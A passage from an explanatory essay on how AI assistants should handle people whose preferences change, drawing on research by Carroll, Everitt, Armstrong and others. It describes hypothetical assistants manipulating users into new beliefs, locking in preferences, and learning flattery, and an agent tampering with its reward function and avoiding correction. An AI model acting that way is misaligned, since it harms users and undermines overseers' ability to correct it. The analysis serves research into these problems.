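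The same curve can explain Alice's change of mind. Suppose a burger gives her a pleasure of 4 on the day she eats it and a harm of 6 the day after. Four days before she would eat it, the pleasure is worth 0.8 to her and the harm 1, so she tells her assistant to refuse. On the day itself, the pleasure is worth 4 and the harm 3, so she orders. Her tastes and her discount curve were the same throughout.

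But her assistant still has two contradictory instructions. Strotz described two remedies: people can bind themselves in advance, or they can make only plans they will actually carry out. Alice tried to bind herself with her first request, and the assistant has to decide whether to let that succeed. It could ignore her discounting and calculate 4 − 6 = −2, which counts against the burger. Many people would accept that answer, but Alice didn't weigh the burger that way beforehand or on the day.

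Discounting also explains only reversals that depend on how soon something will happen. Influenced Bob rates every step differently from natural Bob, including those far in the future, and no discount curve produces that difference from fixed tastes. Summarizing the research since Strotz, Carroll and colleagues similarly say that hyperbolic discounting describes many of the decisions that interest economists, but not human decisions in general.

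### Finding the preferences behind the mistakes

Ignoring Alice's discounting means choosing one point of view and judging everything by it. Carroll and colleagues call this assistance objective privileged reward. The designer picks one cognitive state, θ*, and the assistant maximises the expected sum of Rθ*(s, a, s′) over all steps. The person may never be in state θ*.

Roderick Firth's ideal observer theory (1952) holds that the right evaluation is the one an ideal observer would give. Richard Brandt later described such an observer as fully informed, imaginative, impartial and calm, but otherwise normal. In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a similar idea for AI alignment, called coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI system should aim at what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Yudkowsky had humanity as a whole in mind,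 but Carroll and colleagues note that the same thinking applies to one person.

This helps in Bob's case if the theories are false, because a fully informed Bob wouldn't believe them. It helps less with Nadia. Her ideal self knows everything about the flat, the house and both sets of feelings, and must still decide how much each set counts. If she has to be impartial between the three years, the house wins by 11 to 7, but that result depends on the requirement to be impartial, and present Nadia can ask why she should be impartial about a change she doesn't want.

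We also cannot consult an ideal observer, who Firth thought would have to be omniscient. Carroll and colleagues conclude that finding the true reward function requires either putting a person in a state where they give unbiased answers, which seems impossible, or working backwards from the biased answers that real people give.

Evans and colleagues modelled a person walking to lunch in a small grid of streets with two branches of a donut shop, a vegetarian café and a noodle shop. The person has a fixed utility for each place, but may discount hyperbolically and may have false beliefs about which places are open. Someone who doesn't foresee their own temptation sets out for the café but goes into a donut shop on the way, while someone who does foresee it takes a longer route to avoid the shop. Evans and colleagues then used the model to estimate the person's utilities, beliefs and discounting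 together from the observed routes.

In one test, the walker chose donuts twice and reached the café once, by the longer route. A model without temptation implies that the walker prefers donuts and that the detour was noise. The fuller model gave a 59 per cent probability that the walker prefers the café. When 50 people judged the same routes, 54 per cent thought the walker preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points, so they may have been evenly split.

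Other results suggest how much such judgements depend on what people already assume. Participants who had seen earlier trips suggesting that the walker preferred the café favoured temptation as the explanation. Those who had not seen such trips more often thought that the walker had been mistaken about which places were open, or liked one donut shop better than the other.

Evans and colleagues showed that one can infer a preference that conflicts with most of a person's choices. But they define that preference as the utility before discounting. The walker outside the donut shop, for whom a donut now outweighs a better lunch later, might define it differently.

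Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) openly make the same kind of choice in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They compare a social media user to a party guest who keeps eating potato chips while hoping the host will take the bowl away. In their model, an impulsive "system 1" and a thoughtful "system 2" share control of the user, and they take system 2's preferences as the person's actual ones.

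Each item that system 2 still wants to see is worth v̄ on average, and every item takes time that would be worth W elsewhere. After each item, system 2 wants another with probability q. With probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the content's "moreishness", the item hooks system 1 and the user continues whether or not system 2 wants to. The expected number of items in a session is 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p), and the session's expected value to system 2 is (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

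Suppose v̄ is 2 and W is 1. The table compares two ways for a platform to double the length of a session.

| Content | q | p | Items per session | Value to system 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at the start | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| holds system 2's interest for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| more moreish | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |

A platform that measures only session length can't tell the last two rows apart. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the platform can change only moreishness, the longest sessions are exactly those that are worthless to system 2. If it increases moreishness any further, the user stops visiting.

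This model explains well why a platform that means to help its users can harm them. The reward it privileges is also easy to accept, because few people identify with the part of them that finishes the bowl. Bob is a harder case because, after his conversion, he wants to watch conspiracy videos even on reflection. Giving priority to system 2 doesn't help him, since his system 2 preferences have changed.

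### Why behaviour can't identify the mistakes

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that no amount of watching people can separate their preferences from their mistakes without further assumptions. The paper splits a person into a reward function and a "planner", which contains all the person's biases and turns the reward function into behaviour, and an observer sees only the behaviour.

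Someone who smokes every day might like smoking and plan well. They might instead hate smoking and always do the opposite of what would serve them, or they may have no preferences and a planner that makes them smoke regardless. All three accounts fit the behaviour. The general proof is that, for any reward function, there is a planner that ignores it and produces exactly the observed behaviour. This holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation, including everything they would say if asked about smoking.

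Scientists usually deal with such problems by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann find that this doesn't help when simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so it can't be much simpler than a description of the behaviour itself. Implausible pairs are hardly any longer than that description, because assuming that people want to do whatever they do adds almost nothing to it. Reversing the sign of the reward function and having the planner reverse it back adds very little either, so a sensible account of someone's preferences and its exact negative are about equally simple.

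A realistic account of a person needs far more detail. For example, people will pay more for something after seeing an irrelevant high number, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conjecture that the sensible account is longer than the silly ones.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a machine needs what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which preferences are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People must share some of these assumptions, since they can agree that a friend is making a mistake. But their agreement has limits. In a 1974 study that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people what the rational choice was in a well-known puzzle about gambles. People disagreed, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. If someone's view of their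 own rationality depends on which argument they heard last, a machine can hardly treat that view as the final word on what they prefer.

The result applies to Bob because Armstrong and Mindermann extend their model to manipulation. Suppose someone's behaviour changes after a manipulative intervention. They may be rational throughout and now have a new reward function, or their reward function may be unchanged and the intervention has forced them to act against it. Both explanations predict the same behaviour, so we can't tell from Influenced Bob's viewing history whether his preferences have changed or he has lost the ability to act on them.

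The proof concerns only behaviour, and Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which looking inside the person helps. A poker player with a strong hand calls a bet. She may want to win money or to lose it to an opponent she hopes to charm, and an observer who can see her decision procedure can tell which. If she estimates her chances from her cards and calls because her chances look good, she wants the money. If she estimates them from her opponent's confident manner and calls because they look bad, she wants to lose. This works only if the observer knows what the steps of her procedure mean, which is far from easy with a human brain. Even a perfect reading of influenced Bob's brain might show only that he now sincerely wants conspiracy theories.

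Privileged reward is risky when the designer gets θ* wrong, and can be uncomfortable even when the designer gets it right. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that an assistant that knew an irrational person's true reward function could often increase that person's reward by making decisions for them. They admit that their model cannot represent a person's interest in running their own life.

### How much does Diana's case depend on missing facts?

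If behaviour can't identify the right judge, the structure of the whole situation may not either. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Diana and her AI trainer, whose case has the same rewards and transitions as Bob's. In a system that starts at random in one of the two cases, no rule based on rewards and transitions alone can side with both energised Diana and natural Bob.

This is a problem only if energised Diana and natural Bob are the right judges, which Carroll and colleagues grant only for the sake of argument. When they rate policies for all their examples, they mark leaving Diana alone as more or less acceptable and nudging her as hard to assess. By those ratings, the argument fails because a rule that always sides with the first self handles both cases acceptably.

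But it is easy to find a case that contrasts more strongly with Bob's. Suppose Tom is severely depressed and refuses treatment, but once treated, he is glad of it and wants doctors to treat him again if he relapses, whatever he says at the time. With the same numbers as before, Tom's case is mathematically identical to Bob's. Yet far more people will side with the treated Tom than with the energised Diana, and hardly any of them will side with the influenced Bob.

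Tom and Bob look the same only because the model leaves things out, including the consequences of an action. Adding those consequences can remove the ambiguity when the person didn't know about them. If the trainer tells Diana that a workout will lift her mood all evening, and she believes it, she may come to want the nudge while still tired, and both selves then agree. If she already knew this and still wants to stay on the couch, telling her changes nothing.

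The model could also record how each change came about. Suppose the conspiracy theories are false and Tom's doctors told him the truth. A designer can then let the later self judge unless false claims produced that self. This rule favors treated Tom and natural Bob, as most people wanted.

So the argument does depend on missing facts, and more heavily than Carroll and colleagues' "partially" suggests. In a complete enough model, no two situations would have the same description, and a rule could treat each one differently. The argument still holds for systems that learn only ratings and transitions, as most current ones do. Such systems may not even learn the ratings on a common scale, so a 100 from treated Tom may not mean the same as a 100 from influenced Bob.

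A richer description of the person still doesn't determine which facts should count. We based the rule about false claims on our verdicts on Bob and Tom, and another case can undermine it. Suppose the system shows Bob only true stories about real cover-ups, thousands of them, until he sees cover-ups everywhere and wants to hear about nothing else. The model can record every story and that each one is true, but because none of them is false, the rule now entitles this Bob to judge.

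## Whose judgement should count: the person's before, during or after?

The facts about Bob don't settle whose ratings to use, so a designer has to choose. In Carroll and colleagues' terms, the simplest assistance objectives judge each step by the ratings the person would give at that step (real-time reward), at the start (initial reward), or at the end (final reward). There is a good argument for each objective, but also a simple example in which the policy it ranks best is one that hardly anyone would call help.

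### Judging each moment by the person who lives it

Real-time reward adds up the ratings that the person gives as events unfold. Over ten steps, with θ₀ for the person's cognitive state at the start and θ₁₀ for their state after the last step, the score is

U(ξ) = Rθ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + Rθ₁(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + Rθ₉(s₉, a₉, s₁₀).

The best argument for using the person's judgement at the time is that the person living through a moment has the strongest claim to judge it. Someone who loved loud concerts at twenty and prefers gardening at sixty shouldn't have to spend their sixties at concerts. The rule also works well for the ten lunches, where each day's meal depends on that day's appetite.

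This is the rule under which converting Bob scored 800 over ten steps and leaving him alone scored 100. Over two steps, converting him scores lower than leaving him alone, because natural Bob rates the first step at −100. Over three steps, converting him scores 100 and leaving him alone scores 30, and the gap grows with each further step.

A committed defender can accept this result because, if the numbers are right, the converted Bob enjoys his days ten times as much as the old Bob did, and nine good moments outweigh one bad one. Carroll and colleagues reply that this argument relies on two disputed assumptions, that the value of a stretch of life is the sum of the values of its moments and that the ratings of different selves are on the same scale. Their own objectives also add up ratings, so the second assumption is the one that matters here. Someone who grants both must still trust that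 a reward-learning method measured the two Bobs accurately enough to compare them.

One could also argue that natural Bob's −100 is too mild, because he would object far more strongly if he knew what that first step would lead to. To prevent his conversion over ten steps, he would have to rate the first step below −800. At −801, converting him scores −801 + 900 = 99, which is less than the 100 for inaction. But influenced Bob could then raise his ratings from 100 to 101, which brings the total to −801 + 909 = 108, and natural Bob would have to lower his rating again. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting and point out that the adjustments never end. The adjusted ratings would also no longer measure how good or bad each step is for Bob.

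Real-time reward can override the selves even when they agree. In an earlier example, both selves prefer inaction to influence, the original self by 5 to 0 and the influenced self by 25 to 20. As with Bob, influence produces the influenced self at the next step, and inaction brings back the original self.

| Plan over ten steps | Real-time reward | Total according to the original self | Total according to the influenced self |
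|---|---|---|---|
| inaction throughout | 50 | 50 | 250 |
| influence nine times, then inaction | 185 | 5 | 205 |

The plan's real-time reward of 185 is the sum of 0 for the first step, 20 for each of the next eight and 25 for the last, when there is no later step to prepare for. No other plan has a higher real-time reward, yet both selves consider this one worse than inaction.

This happens because the influenced self rates everything 20 points higher. In an ordinary MDP with a fixed number of steps, adding 20 to every rating raises all totals equally, so the best policy stays the same. Here, the extra 20 applies only while the person is influenced, so the assistant can collect it by keeping them influenced. Without the extra points, the second plan would score 5 and inaction would still score 50.

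Much therefore depends on what the 20 points represent. If the person has merely become a more generous rater, like a guest who starts giving every hotel five stars, the assistant has achieved nothing. But suppose the influence is a cold shower, which the person would rather skip at every moment, though the whole day feels better afterwards. Many people would say the shower is worth taking and the ratings left out its main benefit. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that people in their model can't directly rate a move from one reward function to another. They also ask whether the assistant should shift the person into the state with the higher ratings, and answer that it should respect a view the person holds in both states. That seems right if the ratings include everything that matters to the person, but they may leave out benefits like those of the shower.

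### Keeping faith with the first self

Initial reward uses the ratings of the first self throughout:

U(ξ) = Rθ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + Rθ₀(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + Rθ₀(s₉, a₉, s₁₀).

Later ratings never enter this score, so the assistant gains nothing by making the person easier to please. The rule also gives weight to the person's earlier promises. For example, an assistant that maximises the health-conscious Alice's initial reward will refuse her the burger.

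Going by the person's initial judgement works for Bob too if he starts as his natural self, because the best policy is then to leave him alone. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system starts, the best policy is to show him conspiracy theories at every step. If he later returns to his natural self by chance, he will want no more of them, but the system still goes by his ratings from the first day, so it shows him another and he becomes a conspiracy theorist again.

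Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in, which means holding a person to a reward function they would otherwise have left. They borrow the term from the worry that advanced AI could permanently fix a whole society's values, and apply it to one person's dealings with one system. Asking Bob for new ratings every month may not help, because if the system has kept him a conspiracy theorist, he will ask for more of the same.

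An assistant can also lock in someone's current preferences by keeping them from trying anything new. Carroll and colleagues imagine a robot that helps a human player make soup in a version of the video game *Overcooked*. Besides the game score, the player gets a bonus of θ for each onion she puts in a pot and 1 − θ for each plate she delivers. Doing a job makes her like it more, so each onion moves θ halfway towards 1 and each plate halves it. She starts at θ = 0, where only plates earn her a bonus.

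At one point, she could drop an onion into a pot on her way across the kitchen, which would take almost no effort and help the score. But this would raise θ to ½, and she would then want to spend more of her time on onions, which has no extra value by her original ratings. A robot that maximises initial reward therefore gets in her way before she can pick up the onion. Under real-time reward, the robot instead has a reason to steer her towards onions. Every soup takes three onions and only one plate, so a player who likes onions can collect more bonuses. The robot can block the plates until she gives up, starts on the onions and learns to like them.

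It is also unclear why the first self should have so much authority. Parfit (1973) argued in *Later selves and moral principles* that a person's identity over time consists of psychological and physical continuities, which come in degrees, and that past commitments bind less as the connections weaken. On this view, an assistant has a good reason to hold Alice to a request from last week, and a weaker one to hold her to a request from thirty years ago. Initial reward treats both requests as fully binding. It also makes the outcome depend heavily on when the person first uses the assistant. If Alice had started on a day when she wanted a burger, the assistant would keep using that day's preferences to guide her diet.

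### How serving the first self can change the person

An assistant that serves the first self may still change that self. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it, though his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will hate it.

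Under initial reward, the best policy is to push Derek into poetry and keep him there, because only ambitious Derek's ratings count and he rates a poet's life highly. Once he is a poet, Derek rates each step at −10, so nine steps come to −90. Even if he rated each step at −10,000, the best policy would be the same, since his later ratings don't affect it. Carroll and colleagues conclude that initial reward can lead to outcomes that are arbitrarily bad by real-time reward.

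The life Derek asked for changes what he wants, though the assistant doesn't aim for that change. The argument for initial reward was that an assistant has no reason to change people if it gains nothing from the change, but it may still change them as a side effect of pursuing something else. Many ambitions are like Derek's, because a person can't become a surgeon or a monk and keep all of their old tastes.

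In another example, the assistant can achieve the person's original goal only by changing it. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The assistant can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three, and he then drinks two. By his original standard, his score rises from −1 to 0, the highest possible. By his new standard, it is −5, because he still misses his target and now worries about it as well. Carroll and colleagues admit that the example is somewhat implausible, although people do something similar when they set their watches ten minutes fast.

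### The case for hindsight

Final reward lets the person judge everything at the end:

U(ξ) = Rθ₁₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + Rθ₁₀(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + Rθ₁₀(s₉, a₉, s₁₀).

People often understand what was good for them only afterwards, when they know how things turned out and have had time to refine what they want. A pianist may be grateful for years of scales that she resented as a child. Carroll and colleagues cite a similar idea from a 2019 paper by L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein, that nudging someone towards a choice is legitimate if the person judges afterwards that they are better off.

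Under final reward, showing Bob conspiracy theories at all ten steps scores 1000, and doing nothing scores 100. Showing him the theories scores 200 more than it does under real-time reward because Bob, once influenced, rates the first step at +100 instead of −100.

Under real-time reward, the system needed at least three steps to make up for natural Bob's complaint, and a strong enough complaint would have stopped it. Under final reward, a single step is enough, since converting Bob scores 100 and leaving him alone scores 10. No complaint from natural Bob, however strong, can change this, because his ratings count only if he is still there at the end.

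The assistant can thus choose which self judges it, even without changing anything else. In the example where both selves prefer inaction, the best plan under final reward is to leave the person alone for nine steps and influence them at the tenth. The influenced self then looks back and scores the plan at 9 × 25 + 20 = 245. If the assistant had done nothing at the tenth step either, the original self would have given a score of only 50, even though the first nine steps are the same in both cases.

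Derek fares even worse. Under final reward, the best policy is to push him into poetry at every step except the last. In the model, his ambition returns when he gives up poetry, so the ambitious Derek judges the whole episode and is satisfied with a life he hated while living it.

Carroll and colleagues expect final reward to give an assistant even more licence to influence people than real-time reward does. This seems right, and it suggests that hindsight is most trustworthy when the events being judged did little to shape the person judging them. But this can't be a strict condition, because the piano lessons also helped to shape the adult who is grateful for them, and few people would dismiss her gratitude for that reason.

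### Doing what the person wants now

Many people would prefer a simpler rule: do what the person wants now, and change course if they change their mind. At each step t, the assistant takes the person's current ratings, Rθₜ, and plans as if they will apply to the whole future. It takes the first action of the best plan, then checks the person's ratings again and replans. Carroll and colleagues describe this as a version of initial reward in which every step counts as a new start. They link it to what Parfit called the present-aim theory, on which it is rational for people to act on their present aims without giving special weight to their future ones.

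*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that interfere with their own reward function, which is typically a computer program that a user can update. In one example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. The user wants diamonds in a goal area, but the reward function mistakenly starts out rewarding rocks. The agent can visit the user, who will correct the function, or step on tiles that alter it directly.

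A standard agent, which uses real-time reward, scores each moment by the reward function in force at that moment. Its best policy is to step on the tiles that change this function so that rocks and diamonds both earn points, then collect both. An agent that plans by its current function doesn't step on the tiles, because changing the function wouldn't bring more rocks into the goal area.

Such an agent avoids the user if its plans account for how a correction would change its behaviour, because with a corrected reward function it would stop collecting rocks. If it instead plans as though it will follow its current function forever, it has no reason to avoid the user or to seek a correction. When a correction comes, it may have to make room for diamonds by removing the rocks it has just pushed into the goal area. Everitt and colleagues call this behaviour time-inconsistent.

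An assistant that ignores future changes of mind plans healthy meals for Alice for as long as she wants them, and orders fast food when she asks for it. This respects her freedom to change her mind, but it makes her first request useless. That request was for help at times when she would no longer want it, and at those times the assistant acts only on her desire for fast food.

An assistant that anticipates changes in a person's objectives has a reason to prevent them. While serving the health-conscious Alice, it might keep her away from burger advertisements, because if she developed a craving, its later actions would work against her diet. This comes closer to what she first asked for. But once Bob has been influenced to believe conspiracy theories, the same assistant would keep him away from anyone who might talk him out of them.

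One might therefore prefer the assistant that ignores future changes, but its advantage depends on two conditions. Everitt and colleagues show that such an agent gains nothing by influencing its reward function if the reward depends only on the state of the world and the reward function affects the world only through the agent's own actions. The second condition rarely holds when the reward function belongs to a person. If Alice craves a burger, she can walk to a burger bar by herself, so an assistant that is currently planning for her health has a reason to prevent the craving, even if it ignores how the craving would change its own plans. Everitt and colleagues note that their conditions may not fully hold in many settings and recommend judging each case separately.

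Replanning makes lock-in less severe. If a converted Bob returns to his natural self by chance, the assistant stops showing him conspiracy theories at the next step, whereas under plain initial reward it would convert him again. But as long as he remains a conspiracy theorist, the assistant continues to show him conspiracy theories, which maintains his belief in them.

Derek's case becomes a cycle in which the assistant pushes him into poetry while he is ambitious, leaves him alone once he is unhappy, and pushes him again when his ambition returns. Replanning under final reward is worse if the assistant plans at least two steps ahead. It always plans to let Derek stop at the last step, but it makes a new plan after every step, so the last step never arrives and he remains a poet.

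Frequent changes of mind can even lead to a result that no self wants. Suppose Ravi has one free corner in his garden, which could hold a pond or a shed. Either takes two days to build, and starting on one means clearing the other away. On odd days, he values each day with a finished pond at 5 and each day with a finished shed at 1. On even days, he reverses these values. A day with neither is always worth 0.

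Each day, his assistant plans seven days ahead using that day's ratings. On the first day, it digs half a pond. On the second, starting the shed at once would give six days with a shed, worth 30. Finishing the pond first and then building the shed would give 1 + 0 + 5 × 5 = 26, and keeping the pond all week would give only 7. So the assistant fills in the hole and starts the shed. The next morning, it clears away the half-built shed and digs another pond. Each plan is the best one by that day's ratings, but the assistant drops it before Ravi benefits. It never finishes either project, although on any day he would rather have a pond or a shed than a muddy corner.

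The opposite weakness appears when a decision is hard to reverse. Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent that cares only about its current objective may leave itself unable to achieve the next one. An assistant that plans by Nadia's present ratings signs the three-year lease on the city flat. A year later, Nadia wants to live in the village but is tied to the flat for two more years.

Carroll and colleagues worked out the best policies for their examples under all these rules, and under others that look only one step ahead or limit influence. They rated most of the results, but not those for replanning. The ratings in brackets below are their own moral judgements, which they say readers may object to and shouldn't treat as ground truth.

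| Objective | Bob, starting as his natural self | Derek, starting ambitious | Diana, starting tired | Charlie, wanting two units of water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | converts him (bad) | leaves him alone (good) | nudges her (hard to assess) | leaves him alone (more or less good) |
| Initial reward | leaves him alone (good) | pushes him into poetry (bad) | leaves her alone (more or less good) | raises his target (hard to assess) |
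| Final reward | converts him (bad) | pushes him until the last step (bad) | nudges her (hard to assess) | leaves him alone (more or less good) |
| Replanning for the current self | leaves him alone | pushes him while he is ambitious | leaves her alone | raises his target |

The verdicts on Derek are the easiest to dispute. He wanted to be a poet even if it made him unhappy, and plenty of people admire writers who gave up happiness for their work. Anyone who agrees with him will think an assistant maximising real-time reward lets him down by leaving him in peace.

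## Which choice do current training methods make without stating it?

Developers who assume that preferences stay fixed have no reason to choose between these objectives. They fit a single reward function R to clicks, ratings or comparisons and train a system to maximise the total reward. R does not include the cognitive state θ, but everyone who supplied the data was in some cognitive state at the time. Carroll and colleagues therefore argue that each term of the total is really Rθ(s, a, s′) for some θ that the developers never specified.

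### How the timing of feedback picks a judge

Suppose developers ask Bob to rate the first step at which the system shows him conspiracy theories. He answers −100 if they ask just before that step and +100 if they ask just after it. Either way, their data set records the action and the number but not when Bob gave the number, so training treats it as a permanent fact about him.

The same training program can therefore produce opposite systems, depending on when Bob gives his ratings. If natural Bob rates every possible step before the system starts, the trained system leaves him alone. If Bob rates each of ten steps as it comes, or all ten at the end, the trained system turns him into a conspiracy theorist. Step-by-step ratings also omit natural Bob's objection to the later steps, because he is a conspiracy theorist by the time he rates them.

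Carroll and colleagues use this idea to match common training methods to assistance objectives. Two rows of the table cover the same method, with steps counted differently. A token is a word or piece of a word, and one-step optimisation means maximising only the next step's rating.

| Method | When someone judges | Nearest objective |
|---|---|---|
| recommender that plans ahead to maximise clicks | at each step | real-time reward |
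| chatbot trained to maximise the sum of a user's ratings of each reply | after each reply | real-time reward |
| chatbot trained on a user's rating of the whole conversation | at the end | final reward |
| reward model learned once, then maximised over long conversations | before those conversations | initial reward |
| inverse reinforcement learning | before the assistant acts | initial reward |
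| RLHF, with each token as a step | after reading a reply | final reward |
| RLHF, with each reply as a step | after reading a reply | one-step optimisation |

The match is closest for recommenders that use reinforcement learning. Their developers usually equate reward with engagement, such as clicks, and train on logs of past behaviour or on simulated users fitted to those logs. Each click comes from the user as they were at that moment. However, most recommenders in use when Carroll and colleagues wrote chose whatever had the highest predicted immediate engagement, which is closer to one-step optimisation. The distinction is less clear if the system predicts something long-term, such as how long the user will keep watching, and developers repeatedly retrain it.

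For the fourth row, Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot. Its developers first train a reward model to capture what a user wants, then keep that model fixed and use it to score the long simulated conversations on which they train the chatbot. If the user starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will probably encourage them, even if the user would have come to question those patterns without the chatbot.

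Inverse reinforcement learning optimizes a person's initial reward only if demonstrating a task doesn't change what the person wants. A related method infers what people want from the state of their surroundings when a robot first observes them. But someone's bookshelves may hold twenty years of purchases, and their tastes may have changed considerably in that time.

In the original form of RLHF, people watched short clips of an agent's behaviour and picked the better one. A viewer may change their mind during a clip, but they choose after it ends, so the choice reflects their final opinion. Carroll and colleagues extend this reasoning to language models by treating each token as a step that can shift the reader's opinion. They have to assume that annotators return to the same starting state before each reply, perhaps because the annotators all follow the same guidelines.

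If a whole reply counts as one step, the same training looks short-sighted, because it rewards each reply without regard to the rest of the conversation. A long conversation is then a series of one-step plans, one for each reply.

### What happens when different selves share one record

This mapping depends on three assumptions:

- The situation the system observes reveals the cognitive state of the person giving feedback.
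- People in the same situation and cognitive state change in the same way.
- Training covers the situations and cognitive states that the system will meet in use.

The first assumption is reasonable for a recommender that has years of someone's viewing history, because it can often infer the person's state from that history. It is much less reasonable for an annotator who compares two replies to a stranger's question, because nothing in the conversation shows whether the annotator is tired, angry or newly converted to a cause. The other two assumptions let a system learn from many people and apply the results to someone new.

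Without these assumptions, the reward model mixes the judgements of different people and of the same people at different times. Suppose 60 per cent of the ratings in a data set come from natural Bob and 40 per cent from influenced Bob, and the system can't tell them apart. If it learns the average rating for each action, doing nothing scores 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−100) = −34. Showing conspiracy theories scores higher, at 0.6 × (−100) + 0.4 × 100 = −20, so the system shows them.

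Neither Bob holds these averaged views. Natural Bob would have to supply about 65 per cent of the ratings for the system to leave him alone, and his share may depend only on when the developers asked. Carroll and colleagues compare such a mixture to privileged reward, in which everything is evaluated by one fixed reward function, except that here nobody chose the function. They think an accidental mixture is unlikely to strike the right balance, so they regard their own mapping as a favourable interpretation of current methods.

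### Why comparisons work like votes

In RLHF, people usually pick which of two replies they prefer. If 60 per cent of the comparisons come from natural Bob, then doing nothing wins 60 per cent of the time, and the reward model ranks it first. The resulting policy is the opposite of the earlier one, even though the two Bobs and their proportions are the same, because a comparison records which option Bob prefers but not how strongly.

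Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what happens with more than two options. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's feedback but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who is judging or the date of the comparison.

The standard reward model gives each option a a score u(a) and assumes that people prefer a to b with probability exp(u(a)) / (exp(u(a)) + exp(u(b))). Training finds the scores that best fit the data. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with hidden context, these scores rank the options by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an option is preferred to each of the others. The name comes from a voting rule in which a candidate earns points for every rival that a voter ranks below them.

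Suppose Mina asks an assistant to comment on her short stories. It can give blunt criticism, criticism softened with praise, or pure flattery. She makes 60 per cent of her comparisons between these responses when she is rested and 40 per cent on bad days.

| Mina's state | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| rested (60%) | blunt | softened | flattery |
| bad day (40%) | softened | flattery | blunt |

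Blunt criticism beats each alternative 60 per cent of the time, so its Borda count (its average win rate) is 0.6. Softened criticism beats blunt criticism 40 per cent of the time and flattery every time, so its count is 0.7. Flattery's count is 0.2. With flattery's score set at 0, the best-fitting scores are about 1.24 for blunt criticism and 1.55 for softened criticism, so the assistant learns to soften its comments.

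Yet Mina usually prefers blunt criticism to softened criticism, and blunt criticism would win by 60 to 40 if flattery were not an option. Which of her changing preferences prevails therefore depends partly on flattery, which she never ranks first.

Voters can exploit this weakness of the Borda rule, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators could do the same. If rested Mina falsely ranked flattery above softened criticism, softened criticism would fall to 0.4 and flattery would rise to 0.5, so blunt criticism would win. So an earlier self who understood the training method could outvote a later one by misreporting her preferences.

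Comparisons can also hide a rare but urgent need. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most of these users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. The few students who need this information lose far more than the others gain. The same could happen to one person over time, who might find reminders about a crisis helpline annoying on nine days out of ten and badly need one on the tenth.

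If hidden moods add the same kind of random noise to every option, the reward model generally ranks options by their average value, which is probably what a developer wants. In other cases it may not, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average from comparisons alone.

They also tested the effect of mixing two standards in real training data. In one public data set, half of the comparisons reflect which reply is more helpful and half reflect which is more harmless. They trained one reward model on each half and a third on the whole set, then tested all three on prompts designed to trick chatbots into harmful answers. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher for 52 per cent of the prompts, the one trained on harmlessness for 4 per cent, and the one trained on both for 25 per cent.

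Siththaranjan and colleagues then trained models that estimate a range of scores for each reply instead of a single score. In one version, the text of the replies explained 89 per cent of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77 per cent for the harmlessness data, but only 53 per cent for the combined data. Such a drop can warn developers that the data reflect conflicting standards. Here the conflict came from the instructions to annotators. The method could in principle also detect a conflict between a person's rested and unhappy selves, but developers would still have to decide which self to follow.

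### Are these comparisons too loose?

A sceptic can object that anyone can make a training method resemble some objective by describing it suitably. The table above lists RLHF under two different objectives, although the training is the same in both rows. Carroll and colleagues call their mapping informal and write that it depends on what counts as a step, when preferences change, and whether people are judging their own conversations or someone else's. They admit that treating every token as a chance to change someone's preferences is a stretch.

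RLHF is listed under both final reward and one-step optimisation, but the choice between them makes little difference to what training is predicted to reward. If Bob's case has only one step, final reward uses his judgement after that step. One-step optimisation could use his rating from before or after the step, and Carroll and colleagues allow for either. But annotators can judge a reply only after reading it. If we therefore use the later rating, both descriptions imply that training rewards a reply for winning the reader over, whether by informing them or by flattering them.

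The more serious problem is that the annotator and the user are often different people. When a paid annotator judges replies to someone else's question, no one has consulted any of the user's selves. Carroll and colleagues note that the system's incentive is then to influence the annotator. Replies that sway annotators may sway users too, but that needs separate evidence.

The Borda result is a theorem with strict conditions. Siththaranjan and colleagues assume unlimited data, a reward model that can give any score to any option, and comparisons that pair the options at random. If Mina mostly compared blunt criticism with softened criticism, flattery would have less effect on the result. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports a further objection by Dai and Fleisig that a language model can produce an enormous range of replies, unlike an election with its short list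 of candidates, and that the data change as the model does.

Because of these objections, we can't use the mapping alone to say which objective a particular chatbot's training resembles. We also have to know who gave the feedback, when they gave it, and how far ahead outcomes counted in training. But the training still isn't neutral, because someone judged the replies at a particular time, and judging them on a different schedule could have produced a different assistant.

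### Assistants that remember

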